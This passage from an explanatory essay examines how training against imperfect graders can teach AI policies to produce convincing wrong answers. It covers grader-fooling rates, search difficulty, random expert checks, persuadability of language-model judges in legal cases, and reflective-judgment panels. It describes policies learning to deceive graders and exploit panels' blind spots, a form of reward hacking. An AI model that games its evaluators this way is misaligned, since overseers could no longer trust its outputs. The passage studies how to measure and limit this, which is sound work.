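However, access to the facts isn't always enough. Wen and colleagues' evaluators could read the passage or run the program. Training still raised the share of wrong answers they accepted by around 20 percentage points, because the policy had improved specifically in the places they checked.

Occasional thorough checks can help even if the grader gets no better at spotting wrong answers. Suppose an accepted answer earns 1 point, but experts fully check a random 5 per cent of accepted answers and give wrong ones −k points instead. A wrong answer that always fools the grader then earns 0.95 − 0.05k on average, which is negative when k exceeds 19, so training discourages the policy from writing it. Such a large penalty would also punish honest mistakes, so the policy might stop attempting hard questions.

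### How hard the policy searches

The third premise assumes that a convincing wrong answer exists and can be found. Even when one exists, finding it can be extremely hard. For any digital signature, for example, some string of digits would pass as a forgery, but banks rely on the fact that nobody can find it in a reasonable time.

Training reinforces any answer the grader accepts, deceptive or not, so the result depends on which kind of accepted answer the policy produces more often. If the policy produces a right answer in one attempt in ten and a convincing wrong one in one attempt in 10,000, and the grader accepts only these two kinds, then 99.9 per cent of the rewarded answers are right, and the policy will mostly learn to solve the problem.

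On a harder problem, the policy might find a right answer only once in 100,000 attempts. If convincing wrong answers are as common as before, about 91 per cent of the rewarded answers are now wrong, even though the grader and its weaknesses haven't changed. Limited search therefore protects graders less on questions where the policy is less competent, which are the ones where a developer most needs a grader.

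Nobody can give prose the kind of guarantee that cryptographic signatures have. Hwang and colleagues found appeals that moved their judges by trying just seven, and a policy in training makes far more attempts. Kirchner and colleagues' verifiers became harder to fool after training against sneaky provers, but this shows only that fooling them took more search. The honest side has limited resources too. Obfuscated arguments work because a critic can't search the whole argument for the error.

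The sceptical argument is sound when the grader can check nothing and the policy searches thoroughly. It weakens as the grader can verify more claims, and as convincing mistakes become harder to produce relative to correct answers. How far it applies to a given grader and policy has to be measured, and a proof either way would need assumptions that few real tasks meet.

### Judges who hear two good cases

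Every test so far has relied on right answers that somebody could know, but some work has no answer that experts agree on. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, examined language models as judges of hard legal questions. They used 15 cases in which appeal judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models, acting as advocates, wrote a total of 1,200 arguments. Twenty judge set-ups then decided the cases after reading one argument for each side, always from different advocates.

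Suttle and Lillis couldn't count correct verdicts, so they measured how much the verdicts depended on who was arguing. If one advocate wins m₁ of n cases against another, who wins m₂, the judge's *persuadability* for that pair is

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n.

Each advocate appeared at random on either side, so a judge who decided only on the merits would score about 0. If one advocate won 75 of 100 cases, the judge would score 0.25.

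All 20 judges were persuadable. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won about 58 to 70 per cent of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest from 63 to over 90 per cent of the time.

A low score isn't always a good sign, because a judge who tossed a coin, or always favoured the side it read first, would also score 0. In further trials, Suttle and Lillis found evidence that some of the less persuadable models may have trouble telling strong arguments from weak ones. A good judge doesn't simply follow whoever argues best, but they stress that it should be persuadable to some degree, since a fair hearing means little if nothing a party says can change the result.

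The swap test needs right and wrong answers, but in such a case there are only two sides. A researcher could test whether a feature helps both sides equally, but the result would be hard to interpret. A clear summary of the facts may help both sides and improve the decision. A precedent may help only one side, either because it supports that side or because the judge already leaned that way.

Suttle and Lillis suggest a different distinction. An advocate may win by raising a point that the other missed, which gives the judge new information, or by presenting the same points better, which does not. To separate the two, they began some trials by giving the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. If weaker advocates had been losing for lack of good points, the summary should have narrowed the gap. For the ten set-ups with large judge models, it changed average persuadability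 by less than one percentage point.

That is roughly what one would expect if presentation mattered more than content, though a weak advocate may also use a good point badly. But the distinction between presentation and content does not separate persuasion from legibility, because better presentation includes legibility. An advocate who explains a difficult statute clearly adds no new point, but may be the only one whose point the judge understands.

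### If there is no right answer to be fooled about

One view is that the distinction disappears when there is no difference between right and wrong answers. Legibility and illegitimate persuasion both depend on that difference, and without it the grader can't make a false-positive error. Arguments then differ only in how many readers they convince. On this view, a developer who calls a successful style of legal argument "mere rhetoric" is only expressing a different taste. The view is even more plausible for essays, because moving the reader may be part of what makes an essay good.

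Most essays and legal arguments contain claims that are simply true or false, such as what a statute says or whether a cited case exists. The swap test still applies to those claims, so an invented precedent is illegitimate even when the legal question is open.

A judge's inconsistency also sets a minimum for its error rate. Suppose each case has a right verdict, even if nobody knows it, and that verdict doesn't depend on who argues. An advocate assigned to sides at random will be on the wrong side half the time. If it wins 90 per cent of all its cases, it must win at least 80 per cent of those on the wrong side, so at least 40 per cent of the judge's verdicts are mistaken. In general, the judge's error rate is at least as high as its persuadability. For Suttle and Lillis's judges, the strongest and weakest advocates together give minimum error rates of between 13 and 41 per cent.

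Anyone who thinks the distinction no longer holds can escape this by denying that the cases have right verdicts. Suttle and Lillis themselves say that either answer may be defensible in many legal settings. But that is a substantial claim about the law, and anyone who makes it must also accept that a litigant may fairly win or lose depending on which model wrote the brief.

The opposing view replaces ground truth with reflective judgment. An answer counts as good if competent readers would still endorse it after taking plenty of time, hearing the best replies and learning which techniques the writer used. The swap test then checks whether a feature persuades a hurried grader as often for answers these readers would reject on reflection as for those they would endorse.

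For example, a panel might study 40 essays for a week, then endorse 20 and reject 20. A hurried grader accepts 12 of the endorsed essays and 6 of the rejected ones. If opening with a touching anecdote raises these numbers to 15 and 9, the anecdote fails the test because both acceptance rates rise by 15 percentage points. If a plain statement of the thesis changes them to 16 and 5, the statement passes. The test doesn't penalize good prose, since readers often value rhythm and imagery as much after a week as they did at first.

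The panel is also a grader, so it may have blind spots of its own, and a policy trained on its verdicts for long enough would probably learn to exploit them. Reflection therefore works better as an occasional measurement than as a reward. Mahmoud and colleagues likewise kept their panel of stronger models out of training. The panel can still be wrong, but the comparison needs only a standard that is harder to fool than the grader.

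A more serious problem is that reflection doesn't always lead to agreement. The appeal judges in Suttle and Lillis's cases had time, training and lawyers on both sides, and they still disagreed. Reflection therefore gives no single standard for who should win those cases, and the first view may be right about them. Reflection can still settle smaller questions, such as whether a precedent is relevant or an objection has gone unanswered, if judges who disagree about the outcome agree on those. Researchers can find out how far this agreement extends by giving readers more time and more of the opposing arguments, then checking whether their verdicts converge.
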